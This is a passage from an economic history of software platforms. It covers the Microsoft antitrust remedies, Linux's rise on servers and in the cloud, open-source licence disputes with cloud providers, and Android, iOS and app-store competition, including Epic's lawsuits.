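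The judge's case does not depend on the exact count. In 1995, IBM calculated that its own PC division would lose 70% to 90% of its sales if it did not install Windows 95. IBM still hoped then that OS/2 would compete with Windows, so it had good reason to want a lower number.

### What became of the alternatives

Apple sold the Macintosh's hardware and software only as a package. A PC owner who wanted to switch had to buy a new computer, peripherals and programs, and Apple's machines cost substantially more. Apple began licensing its operating system to clone makers in 1995, but the clones took sales from Apple, and Steve Jobs ended the licensing in 1997.

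OS/2 ran on ordinary PCs, so its users did not have to replace their machines. IBM launched the Warp version in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars recruiting developers and trying to clone the Windows application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to call functions built into the operating system. A complete copy would have let every Windows program run on OS/2, but Windows had thousands of APIs and Microsoft kept adding more. IBM stopped recruiting developers in 1996 and kept OS/2 for customers such as banks, at about two and a half times the price of Windows 98.

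Unix had a better claim to be the open alternative, since many companies sold versions of it. In 1988 its owner, AT&T, was working with Sun Microsystems to combine the main versions. IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and others feared this would give Sun an advantage, so they formed the Open Software Foundation to develop their own Unix. AT&T, Sun and their allies responded by forming a second alliance, Unix International. Each side promoted its own graphical interface.

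A common standard called POSIX, also from 1988, specified the functions that every compliant system had to provide. It made programs easier to convert, but the Unix companies used different processors, so a program compiled for a Sun workstation would not run on one from Hewlett-Packard, whereas a compiled PC program ran on any clone. Unix users were therefore divided into several small networks, on expensive machines, while PC users formed one large one. On the desktop, Windows provided more compatibility under a single owner than Unix did as an open system with two committees. The alliances settled their dispute in 1993, when Microsoft was about to release Windows NT, its own system for workstations and servers.

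Linux avoided most of these handicaps because it was free and ran on ordinary PCs. Yet Microsoft had 93.8% of desktop licences in 2002 and Linux had 2.8%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Datamation (2003). Linux already had 23.1% of the server market. IDC counted paid copies of Linux and not free downloads, but Linux would still be far behind on the desktop if its share were several times larger.

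The court had considered whether open source might escape the applications barrier, because volunteers do not need to recover their costs and can write for any system they like. It concluded that there were too few volunteers to write and maintain the range of programs that desktop users wanted. Some PC makers planned to offer Linux, but none intended to install it in place of Windows on an appreciable number of PCs. Microsoft also charged less to makers who shipped nearly all their machines with an operating system installed. This discouraged piracy and meant that a Linux user had usually paid for Windows.

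Windows still leads, though the size of its lead depends on what analysts count. IDC's 2020 figures come from Statista's *Operating systems*, the shares of web use come from *Usage share of operating systems*, and the results of a survey by the games store Steam come from GaugeDB's *Steam Linux Market Share* (2026).

| Date | Measure | Windows | macOS | Linux | ChromeOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
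| 2020 | IDC market share | Over 80% | 7.5% | Not given | Nearly 11% |
| About the end of 2025 | Desktop web use | 71% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| November 2026 | Computers on Steam | 93.57% | 2.25% | 4.18% | Not given |

Much larger changes appeared in the 2026 data, but they probably do not reflect real changes in use. Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) reported a Windows share of 56.55% in June, based on data from the web-traffic firm StatCounter. But StatCounter could not identify the operating system behind about 21% of that month's traffic. If the unidentified traffic resembled the rest, Windows had about 72%, almost exactly its earlier share.

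StatCounter's figures for Linux moved even more. They rose from 3.81% in May to 8.76% in August, fell to 4.54% in September and stood at 6.12% in early December, according to *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter* (Pomeyrol, 2026). Nobody has explained the swings. StatCounter measures browsing rather than counting machines, and TechSpot's *Linux just cracked 10% desktop usage in North America* (2026) raises the possibility that automated traffic, which often comes from Linux computers, inflated the numbers.

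The growth on Steam looks more solid. Linux ran on 1.16% of Steam's computers in November 2021, and its share has more than tripled in the five years since. Part of the reason is Proton, which reproduces enough of the Windows APIs to run Windows games on Linux and is supported by Steam's owner, Valve. Judge Jackson considered such cloning virtually impossible as a commercial strategy. Valve, which had a store to protect from Microsoft, has made it work for games, but Linux still runs on only about one in 24 of Steam's computers.

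### Why Microsoft feared a browser

Netscape's Navigator browser, released in December 1994, complemented Windows, so people could adopt it without giving anything up. It also had its own APIs. A program that relied only on those would run wherever Navigator ran, and Netscape had adapted Navigator to more than fifteen operating systems. Navigator was therefore middleware, which is software that runs on top of an operating system and supports other programs.

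Sun's Java worked similarly. A developer wrote a program once, and a compiler turned it into intermediate code. Each type of computer then needed only a "virtual machine" to translate that code into that computer's instructions. Sun had to get its virtual machine onto Windows PCs without Microsoft's help, and in May 1995 Netscape agreed to include it with every copy of Navigator.

If enough programs had moved to middleware, the number of programs written for Windows would have stopped mattering, and buyers could have chosen an operating system on price and quality. Bill Gates warned in a memo that same month that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". Microsoft had profited when competition made PCs interchangeable, and Netscape was threatening to make operating systems interchangeable too.

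The threat was still distant, because Windows 98 had nearly 10,000 APIs, while Navigator and Java together had fewer than 1,000, too few for a full word processor. Microsoft nevertheless gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, built it into Windows, and used its licences to stop PC makers from promoting Navigator. It also distributed a version of Java that encouraged developers to write programs that worked only on Windows.

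Much of what Gates feared eventually happened. People now use browsers for e-mail, documents and business software. Google's ChromeOS, which is little more than a browser on top of Linux, outsold the Mac in 2020 by IDC's count. A Linux-based system could sell in large numbers on laptops once its users no longer needed many programs written for it, although Google controls ChromeOS much as Microsoft controls Windows.

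### What the remedies required

In June 2000 Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for applications, including Internet Explorer, as The Sedona Conference summarizes. An appeals court cancelled the split in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. The Justice Department then settled, and a new judge approved these main terms in November 2002:

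- Microsoft had to disclose the Windows APIs that its own middleware used.
- It had to license the protocols through which Windows PCs communicated with its servers.
- It had to offer the twenty largest PC makers uniform terms and could not punish them for shipping competing software.
- PC makers and users could hide Internet Explorer and choose another default browser, although Microsoft could leave its code in Windows.

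Disclosure proved difficult to enforce. Microsoft took years to document the protocols adequately, and the court extended its supervision until 2011.

The European Commission pursued a narrower case about workgroup servers, which offices use to share files and printers and to manage employees' accounts. These servers have to work with employees' PCs. Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen report in *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (2017) that Microsoft's share of this market rose from 20% at the start of 1996 to nearly 60% in 2001. The Commission alleged that Microsoft achieved part of this increase by making competitors' servers work badly with Windows. In a 1997 e-mail, Gates wrote of using new protocols to "lock out Sun and Oracle specifically".

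This would not obviously be profitable. Chicago School economists argued that a monopolist can already take its profit through the price of the monopoly product, and may even gain when competitors supply good complements. Genakos and colleagues reply that customers differ. Microsoft might have liked to charge large companies more for Windows and small buyers less. If companies that care less about PC prices also buy more servers, Microsoft could achieve something similar by charging more for server software, but only if competing servers were unattractive.

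The cost to Microsoft is that worse servers make PCs less useful, so it sells fewer copies of Windows. Making competitors' servers less compatible is profitable when:

profit per server licence ÷ profit per Windows licence > Windows licences lost ÷ server licences gained

For example, if Microsoft earned $500 on a server licence and $50 on a copy of Windows, the strategy would be profitable as long as it lost fewer than ten Windows sales for each server licence gained. Using quarterly American sales from 1996 to 2001, the economists estimated both the gain and the loss and found that Microsoft had a strong incentive to reduce compatibility, especially around 2000. They could not determine whether Microsoft acted on that incentive or how much of its growth came from doing so. Two of the three economists had worked as consultants for Sun, whose complaint started the European case.

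In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows. It also required a version of Windows without Microsoft's media player, which Microsoft sold at full price and hardly anyone bought. The order on servers had more effect, but slowly. The Commission fined Microsoft a further €899 million in 2008 for failing to comply. The developers of Samba, free software that lets Linux and Unix servers work with Windows PCs, obtained the documentation in December 2007, after Microsoft had lost its appeal and nine years after Sun's complaint. They made a single payment of €10,000 for it.

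### Did enforcement keep the web open?

None of this restored competition on the desktop or saved Netscape, which had lost most of its users before the settlement. The argument for enforcement is that it deterred Microsoft from using its browser against new rivals. By 2002 about nine in ten people browsed the web with Internet Explorer, so Microsoft could have added features that worked only with its own servers, or steered users to its own search engine. Tim Wu has argued that fear of another prosecution held it back while Google and other young companies grew. Genakos and colleagues also think that antitrust action may have made Microsoft less inclined to reduce compatibility from the late 1990s. Gates said in 2019 that without the antitrust case people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Android. This suggests that the case did restrain the company, although it is also a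 convenient excuse for losing that market.

Sceptics of enforcement can draw on Judge Jackson's findings. He observed that a leading software company rarely loses to a better product of the same kind, but loses when a new technology makes the whole category less important. He expected that the Internet might do this to Windows. On this view, Google succeeded because it needed only a browser, and it would have succeeded with any browser. Intervention also has risks. Every major operating system now comes with a browser, and the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group that supported Microsoft, argued in *As Amicus Curiae In Support Of Defendant Microsoft Corporation’s Proposed Conclusions* that a court order keeping browser functions out of Windows would have left everyone worse off.

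But Judge Jackson also found that a monopolist can delay the technology that will displace it. If he was right, the web would probably have weakened Windows even without enforcement, and enforcement affected how soon that happened. Server markets offer limited evidence of what happens without enforcement. Microsoft's share of workgroup servers roughly tripled before any order took effect, while it never dominated web servers, but the Commission itself thought that Microsoft had an incentive to exclude competitors from workgroup servers and not from web servers.

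## Linux on servers and the rise of the cloud

Linux has remained a minor system on desktops, but on servers it overtook the proprietary versions of Unix and then, at least in the cloud, Windows. Zuckerberg expected the same to happen in AI. Linux's rise on servers took about two decades, and for most of that time Windows was gaining ground too.

### What the market shares measure

Most of the available figures come from IDC, which measured different things at different times. *Open Source Standardization* (West and Dedrick, 2001) reproduces its early shipment counts. The 2002 figures come from InformationWeek's *Windows And Linux Gain Ground*, those for 2005 from CRN's *Windows Steals Top Server OS Spot From Unix* and Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Servers Catching Up with Unix* (2006), and those for 2012 from Morgan's *Proprietary Servers Take Their Lumps, Linux Servers Float On Cloud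 9* (2012). The last row comes from Cloud Native Now's *Azure Linux 4.0 Signals Microsoft’s Commitment to Open Source AI Infrastructure*. It covers only Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and counts cores, the processing units inside a chip.

| Date | Measure | Windows | Linux | Unix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Systems shipped | 18% | 0% | 25% |
| 2000 | Systems shipped | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| 2002 | New paid licences | 55.1% | 23.1% | 11% |
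| 2005 | Revenue from servers | 34.5% | 11% | 34.1% |
| Third quarter of 2012 | Revenue from servers | 51.1% | 21.5% | 17% |
| 2026 | Customers' cores on Azure | Not given | Over two thirds | Not given |

Linux grew at first by winning many of the machines added as the market expanded, rather than by replacing Unix machines. Total shipments nearly tripled between 1995 and 2000, so Unix shipments rose from about 550,000 to 850,000 even though Unix's share fell. Novell's NetWare lost the most share, falling from 35% to 17%.

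Like IDC's desktop figures, the 2002 count leaves out free downloads. Many Linux servers also never appeared in a large manufacturer's sales figures. In September 1999, according to West and Dedrick, users had built 39.5% of Linux servers themselves, and another 14.9% were unbranded clones. Sales figures also missed Linux that companies put on recycled PCs or ran in a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer), as IDC's Al Gillen explained in Galli's *Linux Losing Market Share to Windows Server* (2007). Estimates for the same year could differ widely. IDC's 27% for 2000 is almost three times the figure a director at the chipmaker AMD gave Galli.

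Revenue has a different bias because it counts what customers paid for the whole server. Suppose a company has ten Unix servers that cost $30,000 each and 90 Linux servers that cost $3,000 each. Linux runs on 90% of its machines but accounts for only 47% of its spending. If the company then replaces the Unix servers with cheap Linux ones, all its servers run Linux, but the industry's revenue falls. This helps explain why Linux had 23.1% of paid licences in 2002 but only 11% of revenue three years later. Windows narrowly passed Unix in annual revenue for the first time in 2005, though Unix still led in the last quarter, by 34.3% to 33.6%.

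Economists have tried to value what these statistics leave out. *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (Greenstein and Nagle, 2014) examined 1% of the public web servers in the United States and estimated that Apache alone accounted for $2 billion to $12 billion of missing value, or 1.3% to 8.7% of the country's recorded investment in packaged software. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo later studied more than 200,000 medium and large American organisations from 2001 to 2018 and found over $4.5 billion of unmeasured server software.

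The Azure figure avoids these problems because it measures what customers run, but it counts cores, so large customers dominate it. Microsoft put Linux's share at 66% in 2025 and also reported that ChatGPT needed to run across more than 10 million cores. A few customers of that size could account for much of Linux's lead. Still, Linux leads in Microsoft's own cloud, where Windows would be most likely to have an advantage.

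### Why Linux replaced Unix

The Unix companies sold expensive machines built around their own processors. Linux ran on the Intel-compatible x86 hardware found in ordinary PCs, which was cheap because the PC industry made so much of it. The PC clones that had enriched Microsoft therefore helped Linux too. In 1998 the retailer Burlington Coat Factory bought 1,250 PCs running Linux to manage its 264 stores. Windows ran on the same hardware, but adopters told West and Dedrick that Linux was more reliable. Microsoft seemed to accept that reliability was a problem, since it promoted Windows 2000 as three times more reliable than Windows NT.

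Linux also followed POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, so Unix administrators already knew most of its commands and programmers could port Unix programs to it without rewriting them. Apache and Sendmail, which handled much of the Internet's web and e-mail traffic, were free programs that ran on Unix-like systems. On servers, Linux therefore avoided the shortage of applications that held it back on desktops.

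The network effect was also weaker on servers. A web server communicates with browsers through open protocols, so a site's visitors don't need to know which operating system it runs. A company could put a new website on Linux without changing its other systems. IDC estimated that Internet applications accounted for 40% of spending on Linux servers in 1999.

The importance of the licence is less certain. Linux uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), under which anyone may change the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must publish its source on the same terms. A company that sold an improved Linux could not keep the improvement from its competitors, which made it safer for competitors to work on the same code. The free versions of Berkeley's Unix had a permissive licence that allowed closed copies, and Apple built Mac OS X partly on that code. These versions remained far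 less widely used than Linux, but a legal dispute with AT&T's Unix subsidiary also delayed them in the early 1990s. Apache had a permissive licence too and ran about 60% of web servers in 2000, so a sharing requirement can hardly be essential.

By the late 2000s, Linux was no longer mainly the work of hobbyists. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Survey Confirms Professionalism of Linux Kernel* reported that IBM, Intel, Red Hat, Novell and a few other organisations paid for more than 70% of the work on the kernel, the core of the system. The Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*, which covers 2015 and 2016, attributed 12.9% of changes to Intel, 8.0% to Red Hat and 7.7% to unpaid volunteers. By February 2026 the volunteers' share had fallen to 3.9%, according to Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026), although Corbet could not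 identify the employers behind another 9.8%.

These companies had other things to sell. Intel wanted a reliable operating system that would bring its processors into the market for Internet servers, where Sun was strong. IBM sold hardware and services, and could spend less on its own versions of Unix if it shared the cost of Linux with others. In 2000 it pledged $1 billion to open-source projects. The companies' engineers could divide the work because the kernel has parts that can be improved separately, which is much harder with an AI model's weights.

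No single company controls the kernel. Corbet counted contributions from 227 employers in the latest release. Google made 7.7% of the changes, Red Hat 5.8% and its parent IBM another 1.6%. Maintainers decide whether to accept other people's changes, and Corbet found that Meta's employees had approved 11.8% of these and Google's 9.9%. The cloud and Internet companies have more influence than their own contributions suggest, but they share it with chipmakers and with each other.

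As late as 2007, Linux seemed to have little room left to grow on servers. Galli reported that worldwide growth in shipments of x86 servers running Linux had dropped from about 45% in 2003 to less than 10% in 2006. IDC's Matt Eastwood thought that companies had already moved the easy Unix applications and were reluctant to move the rest. Linux kept growing because a new kind of buyer appeared, and by 2012 Morgan attributed its growth to cloud companies and supercomputers.

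Cloud companies had a strong reason to avoid a licence fee for each server. At a hypothetical $500 per licence, a company with a million servers would pay $500 million. With Linux, it would pay no licence fee, and no supplier could raise the price later. Its engineers could also change the system to suit its data centres without asking permission.

### A model in which Windows stays ahead

Two Harvard Business School professors had studied how a free system competes with one whose owner chooses its price. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006), in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, assumed that a new group of users arrives in each period and chooses between Linux, which is free, and Windows, which is not. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and attract developers of applications. Linux gains more from this learning, so each of its users counts s times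 as much as a Windows user, where s is greater than 1. Windows' lead is then:

lead = W − s × L

W and L are the installed bases of Windows and Linux, and a fraction d of each disappears every period. Windows starts as the more valuable system and remains so while its lead is above a break-even level, k.

For example, suppose the keenest buyer would pay $100 more for Windows than for Linux, the least keen would pay nothing extra, and the rest are spread evenly between them. Microsoft earns most in the short run by charging $50, which wins half of the new users. But if s is 3 and k is 0, each new Linux user counts three times as much as each new Windows user, so Windows would eventually lose its lead, and then nobody would pay for it. At $20, Windows wins 80% of new users, which is enough to keep its lead because 80 is more than 3 × 20. Microsoft earns less at first but can go on charging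 indefinitely.

If Windows wins a constant share q of new users, the two installed bases settle at q/d and (1 − q)/d. Substituting these into the lead shows that Windows stays ahead when:

q > (s + d × k) ÷ (1 + s)

If k is less than 1/d, the right-hand side is less than 1, however large s is. As long as Windows is the more valuable system, Microsoft can win nearly all new users by charging almost nothing, so it can always reach the share it needs. If k is greater than 1/d, even winning every new user would not give Windows the lead it needs, and Microsoft has to leave the market whatever price it charges.

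So faster learning alone never pushes Windows out. Windows stays ahead if it starts ahead, its break-even lead is attainable, and Microsoft gives up some immediate profit to protect its position. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat offered this as an answer to the open-source slogan that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow, because a company, unlike a crowd of contributors, can plan years ahead.

The result changes if some users will choose Linux whatever Windows costs. Suppose these users make up a share e of each new group and would otherwise have bought Windows. Windows can then win at most a share 1 − e of new users. When k is 0, Microsoft has to leave the market once e exceeds 1/(1 + s).

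| s | Share of new users Windows needs | Committed Linux users that force it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 60% | More than 40% |
| 3 | More than 75% | More than 25% |
| 9 | More than 90% | More than 10% |

If Linux improves quickly with use, a small group of committed users is enough to keep it in the market. The economists looked for this effect in 22 countries and found that where government bodies promoted open source, about three more Linux server systems shipped for every 100 Windows ones. This is weak evidence, because governments may have promoted Linux where it was already popular. The economists also warned that such commitments can leave people worse off if Windows is the better system. They added that even competition between the two can do this, because it splits application developers between them.

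Buyers who look ahead may help Windows rather than Linux. If they expect Windows to stay more valuable, they will pay more for it today, which makes it easier for Microsoft to keep its lead. As in Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers' expectations help determine which platform wins.

### What the model missed

The prediction looked good for several years but failed on servers as computing moved to the cloud. Windows' share of server revenue rose from about a third in 2005 to just over half in 2012, but Linux now leads even on Microsoft's Azure. Casadesus-Masanell had told Datamation that Microsoft's advantage seemed too formidable, "at least in clients", meaning users' own computers, and he was right about those.

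The model assumes that each buyer is too small to affect the future of either system, and this assumption failed. It was reasonable for offices that bought a few servers at a time, but not for Amazon, Google and Meta, which filled enormous data centres with Linux machines. Microsoft had little chance of winning these companies back by cutting the price of Windows, so they resembled the committed users in the extended model. They also paid engineers to improve Linux, which probably raised s. The extended model comes much closer to what happened than the original model's main prediction, although nobody has measured s well enough to say how large the committed group had to be.

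Even the extended model does not fit completely, because it implies that Microsoft would leave the market, and Windows servers are still on sale. In the model, all buyers agree on which system is better, so Windows cannot survive in second place. In reality, many companies have programs that need Windows, and they will pay for it even if Linux is better for most other purposes.

Microsoft's interests changed as well. In the model, it earns money only by selling Windows, but on Azure it charges for computing whichever system a customer chooses, so it loses much less when a customer leaves Windows for Linux but stays on Azure. Microsoft gave Linux's developers over 20,000 lines of code in 2009, at first so that Linux would work with Microsoft's virtual-machine software. It was among the five largest corporate contributors by 2011, and it now produces its own version of Linux.

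### Where the profits went

Linux earned little for the companies that tried to sell it directly. Red Hat went public in August 1999 at $14 a share, and its share price passed $250 by December. By the end of 2000, Red Hat and two other Linux companies, Caldera and VA Linux, had each lost at least 93% of their peak value. Red Hat recovered by selling support and tested versions to businesses, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. But the largest profits went to companies that rented out computers running Linux.

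*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The profit figures below come from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

| Cloud service | Market share | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 26% | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion |
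| Microsoft Azure | 19% | $33.2 billion | Not reported separately |
| Google Cloud | 16% | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion |

AWS kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit, and Google Cloud kept 36%. AWS produced less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but 63% of its operating profit.

The three companies together had 61% of the market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives their combined share as 61%, 62% and 63% in the third quarters of the three previous years. So their combined share stayed about the same while the market more than doubled, although Amazon lost share to the other two. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered the top ten for the first time. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

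The cloud market is much less concentrated than desktop operating systems were under Microsoft. A common measure of concentration sums the squares of all firms' percentage shares. The total for the cloud is about 1,370, roughly the same as for a market divided equally among seven firms. For operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, the total was more than 9,000 because Windows had a 95% share.

Linux makes it easier to change clouds, because a program that runs on Linux in one data centre will usually run in another. But customers are also tied to a provider by its own databases and management tools, and by the data they would have to move. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, expects these ties to bring in AI business, since customers want AI close to data and applications that are mostly on AWS already. A new competitor also has to pay for data centres, and free software doesn't reduce that cost.

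### Developers against cloud companies

Cloud providers could also sell open-source programs written by smaller software companies. A company would write a database, give it away and earn money from support or a hosted version. A cloud provider could then offer the same database to its existing customers, usually with no obligation to pay the developer or contribute improvements.

The GPL did not prevent this. It requires people to publish their changes only if they distribute copies, and a cloud provider that runs a program on its own servers does not distribute copies. The Affero GPL (AGPL) closes part of the gap by requiring anyone who modifies a program and offers it over a network to give users the modified source, but a provider can comply and still keep all the revenue.

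MongoDB, whose database used the AGPL, went further in 2018 with its own Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone who offers the database as a service must publish the source code of all the software used to provide it, including backup, monitoring and storage software. A large cloud provider would have to release much of its own system. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept the SSPL because it singles out one kind of use. Three other companies later adopted restrictive licences.

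| Company and program | Old licence | New terms | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | AGPL | SSPL, 2018 | Amazon launched a compatible database in 2019 |
| Elastic, the Elasticsearch search engine | Apache, permissive | SSPL or Elastic's own licence, 2021 | Amazon created OpenSearch from the last open version |
| HashiCorp, the Terraform tool for managing cloud systems | Mozilla, partly permissive | Business Source License, 2023 | Smaller companies created OpenTofu |
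| Redis, a fast in-memory database | BSD, permissive | SSPL or Redis's own licence, 2024 | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed Valkey |

HashiCorp's dispute was somewhat different. The company's new licence barred others from using Terraform in products that competed with its own, and the strongest opposition came from small firms that had built businesses around the program.

A company cannot withdraw code it has already released by changing the licence. OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey are forks, separate projects that continue from the last open version, and all three now belong to the Linux Foundation. Cloud providers can afford the engineers needed to maintain a fork, and they already have the customers. Amazon could switch its Redis service to Valkey without persuading each user to install a new program.

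MongoDB fared fairly well. Amazon had to imitate its database without using the newer code, and most of MongoDB's revenue now comes from Atlas, a hosted service that runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. MongoDB pays these companies for computing while competing with them for database customers. Elastic in 2024 and Redis in 2025 went back to offering an open-source licence, the AGPL, but by then OpenSearch and Valkey had their own developers and users.

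## Smartphones: Android, the iPhone and their app stores

Amazon and other large companies have tried to maintain their own forks of Android, the phone operating system whose core is open source. Outside China, these forks have mostly failed.

Google bought Android, then a start-up, in 2005. The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, a year after Apple's iPhone. Any manufacturer could use Android without paying a licence fee, whereas only Apple makes phones that run iOS, its system for the iPhone. Google gave Android away largely to protect its search advertising, since the owner of another phone system could have steered users to a different search engine.

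### Android leads in phones, Apple in money

Apple shipped 20% of the world's smartphones in 2025 and Samsung shipped 19%, according to Digital Camera World's *Apple led global smartphone market in 2025, overtaking Samsung at the post*. Nearly all non-Apple phones ran Android, apart from some of Huawei's, so Android had a little under 80% of new phones.

Apple's phones cost far more on average than its competitors' phones. The research firm Counterpoint put their average price at $908 in the first quarter of 2026, as Wccftech reported, and Apple's share at 21% of shipments and 48% of revenue. These figures imply an average of about $260 for other companies' phones. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts Apple's share of revenue at 53%. The two firms nearly agree on Apple's revenue, at $56 billion and $57 billion, and differ mainly on its competitors' revenue. Apple sold 65% of phones with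 wholesale prices of $600 or more in the first half of 2026, according to KNTS, in *Apple takes 65% of premium smartphone sales*.

| Measure | Date | Apple's share |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 2025 | 20% |
| Phones at $600 or more | First half of 2026 | 65% |
| Revenue from phones | First quarter of 2026 | 48% or 53% |
| Operating profit from phones | 2022 | 85% |
| Spending in Apple's and Google's app stores | 2024 | 72% |

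The profit figure is an older Counterpoint estimate, but Apple's lead has probably lasted. Ma (2026), in *Global Smartphone Gross Profit Tracker by Brand, Q2 2026*, reports that the industry's gross margin was 26% and that margins fell from a year earlier at every major manufacturer except Apple. Apple's gross margin on all its products, including Macs and iPads, was about 37% in its 2025 financial year. If iPhones earn the same margin and bring in 48% of the industry's revenue, Apple earns roughly two thirds of the industry's gross profit.

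The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people spent about $92 billion in Apple's app store in 2024 and $36 billion in Google's. The estimate leaves out China's many Android stores, so Apple's share of all app spending is lower than its share of spending in these two stores.

None of these measures captures most of what Google earns from Android, because Google sells few phones. In 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's code, told a court that Android had brought Google $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit since its launch.

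### How Google kept control of open code

Anyone may copy Android's core, but a phone with only the core lacks much of what buyers expect. Google keeps its app store, Google Play, proprietary, along with a background program called Play services. Other companies' apps use Play services for notifications, location, sign-in and payments, and many work badly or not at all without it. Over the years Google moved functions from the open core into its proprietary programs. This let it update old phones without waiting for the manufacturers, but left competitors with less to copy.

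A manufacturer that wants Google's programs has to pass compatibility tests, which check that standard Android apps will run on its phones. It also has to sign contracts. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes the ones that the European Commission challenged:

- **Distribution agreements:** manufacturers that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser.
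- **Anti-fragmentation agreements:** manufacturers that wanted the Play Store and Google Search could not sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved.
- **Revenue share agreements:** manufacturers and network operators got part of Google's advertising revenue if they did not preinstall a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

The anti-fragmentation agreements made it very risky for manufacturers to experiment. If a manufacturer sold 50 million phones a year with Google's apps and tried an unapproved version of Android on another million, it would risk its licence for all 50 million. No likely profit on the extra million could justify that. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone that ran Aliyun, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba said Google had threatened to stop working with Acer on Android.

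Google argued that incompatible versions of Android would force developers to write for many slightly different systems. The history of Unix suggests this was a real danger. But Google could have used the tests to certify compatible phones and let manufacturers sell other phones without the certificate. The Court of Justice upheld the rejection of Google's justification.

Google also pays to be the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling in the US government's case over search put these payments at $26.3 billion in 2021, shared among Apple, phone manufacturers, network operators and browser developers. Apple received about $20 billion in 2022. Google therefore pays to reach users of Apple's closed system, and Apple profits from search without running a search engine. In 2025, Mehta barred exclusive contracts but let the payments continue.

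### Android without Google

Amazon released its Fire Phone in July 2014 with its own version of Android and no Google apps. It cost $199 with a two-year contract. Amazon's store had about 240,000 apps, roughly a fifth as many as Google Play, and did not offer Google Maps or YouTube. Within two months Amazon had cut the price to 99 cents. It then wrote off $170 million, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and stopped selling the phone in 2015.

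The missing apps were only one of the phone's problems. It was expensive at first, only one American network sold it, and its main novelty was a 3-D effect that few people wanted. Amazon's tablets use the same software and have sold well for years, probably because they are cheap and people mainly use them for films and books. Amazon's system might have done better if other manufacturers had used it, but the Commission found evidence that Google's contracts had stopped several large ones from doing so.

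Huawei's case is a cleaner test of how much Google's apps matter. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, so Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones, though Huawei could still use Android's open-source core. In the second quarter of 2020, according to the research firm Canalys, Huawei's shipments fell 27% outside mainland China and rose 8% inside it. Buyers abroad expected Google's apps, which phones in mainland China already lacked. Part of the difference came from the pandemic, which was then hitting other markets harder, and from patriotic buying in China.

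Later figures are harder to interpret because the United States also cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips in 2020, and the company's sales collapsed everywhere. Huawei has since recovered at home with Chinese-made chips and its own HarmonyOS, whose latest versions no longer run Android apps. It was China's largest smartphone vendor in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026).

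Android phones in China lack Google's apps and services because Google Play does not operate there. Developers write for local notification and payment services, and manufacturers do not lose customers by omitting Google's. Xiaomi and others can sell phones without Google's apps in China and with them abroad, as long as all the phones pass the compatibility tests.

China's app stores compete with one another but still charge high commissions. Phone manufacturers' stores there have commonly taken 50% of the revenue from games, more than Apple or Google charged. Each manufacturer preinstalls its own store, so a developer needs Oppo's store to reach Oppo's customers easily. Some successful games, such as *Genshin Impact*, launched without the largest of these stores, but a less famous game would struggle to do the same.

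### What a store controls

In most countries Apple's App Store is the only practical source of iPhone apps. Apple's staff review each app before users can install it, and reject those that break its rules on subjects such as privacy and pornography. This control makes app stores a possible place to enforce rules on AI.

Apple enforces its decisions through code signing. A developer attaches a digital signature to an app, and the phone checks the signature before running the app. iPhones accept only signatures that trace back to a certificate from Apple, so Apple can shut out a developer by withdrawing the certificate. Android developers have traditionally created their own signing keys. An Android signature proves that an update comes from whoever wrote the original app, but does not identify the developer.

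Apple and Google long required apps that sold digital goods to use the store's payment system, and they limited what developers could tell users about lower prices elsewhere. Without such rules, a commission would be hard to collect, because a developer could give an app away and charge on its own website. The usual commission on digital goods was 30%, and sellers of physical goods paid none. Both companies cut the rate to 15% for smaller developers in 2021.

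Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, deliberately broke the payment rules in August 2020 by offering players a $9.99 pack of game currency for $7.99 if they paid Epic directly. Even at the lower price, Epic earned more than the $6.99 it would have received through a store. Apple and Google removed the game, and Epic sued both.

### Epic's two lawsuits

Apple won most of its case in 2021, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that its store policies did not break federal antitrust law, but she ordered it to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed links in 2024 but charged a commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through them, as MacRumors (2025) reports. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in "willful violation" of her order and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases.

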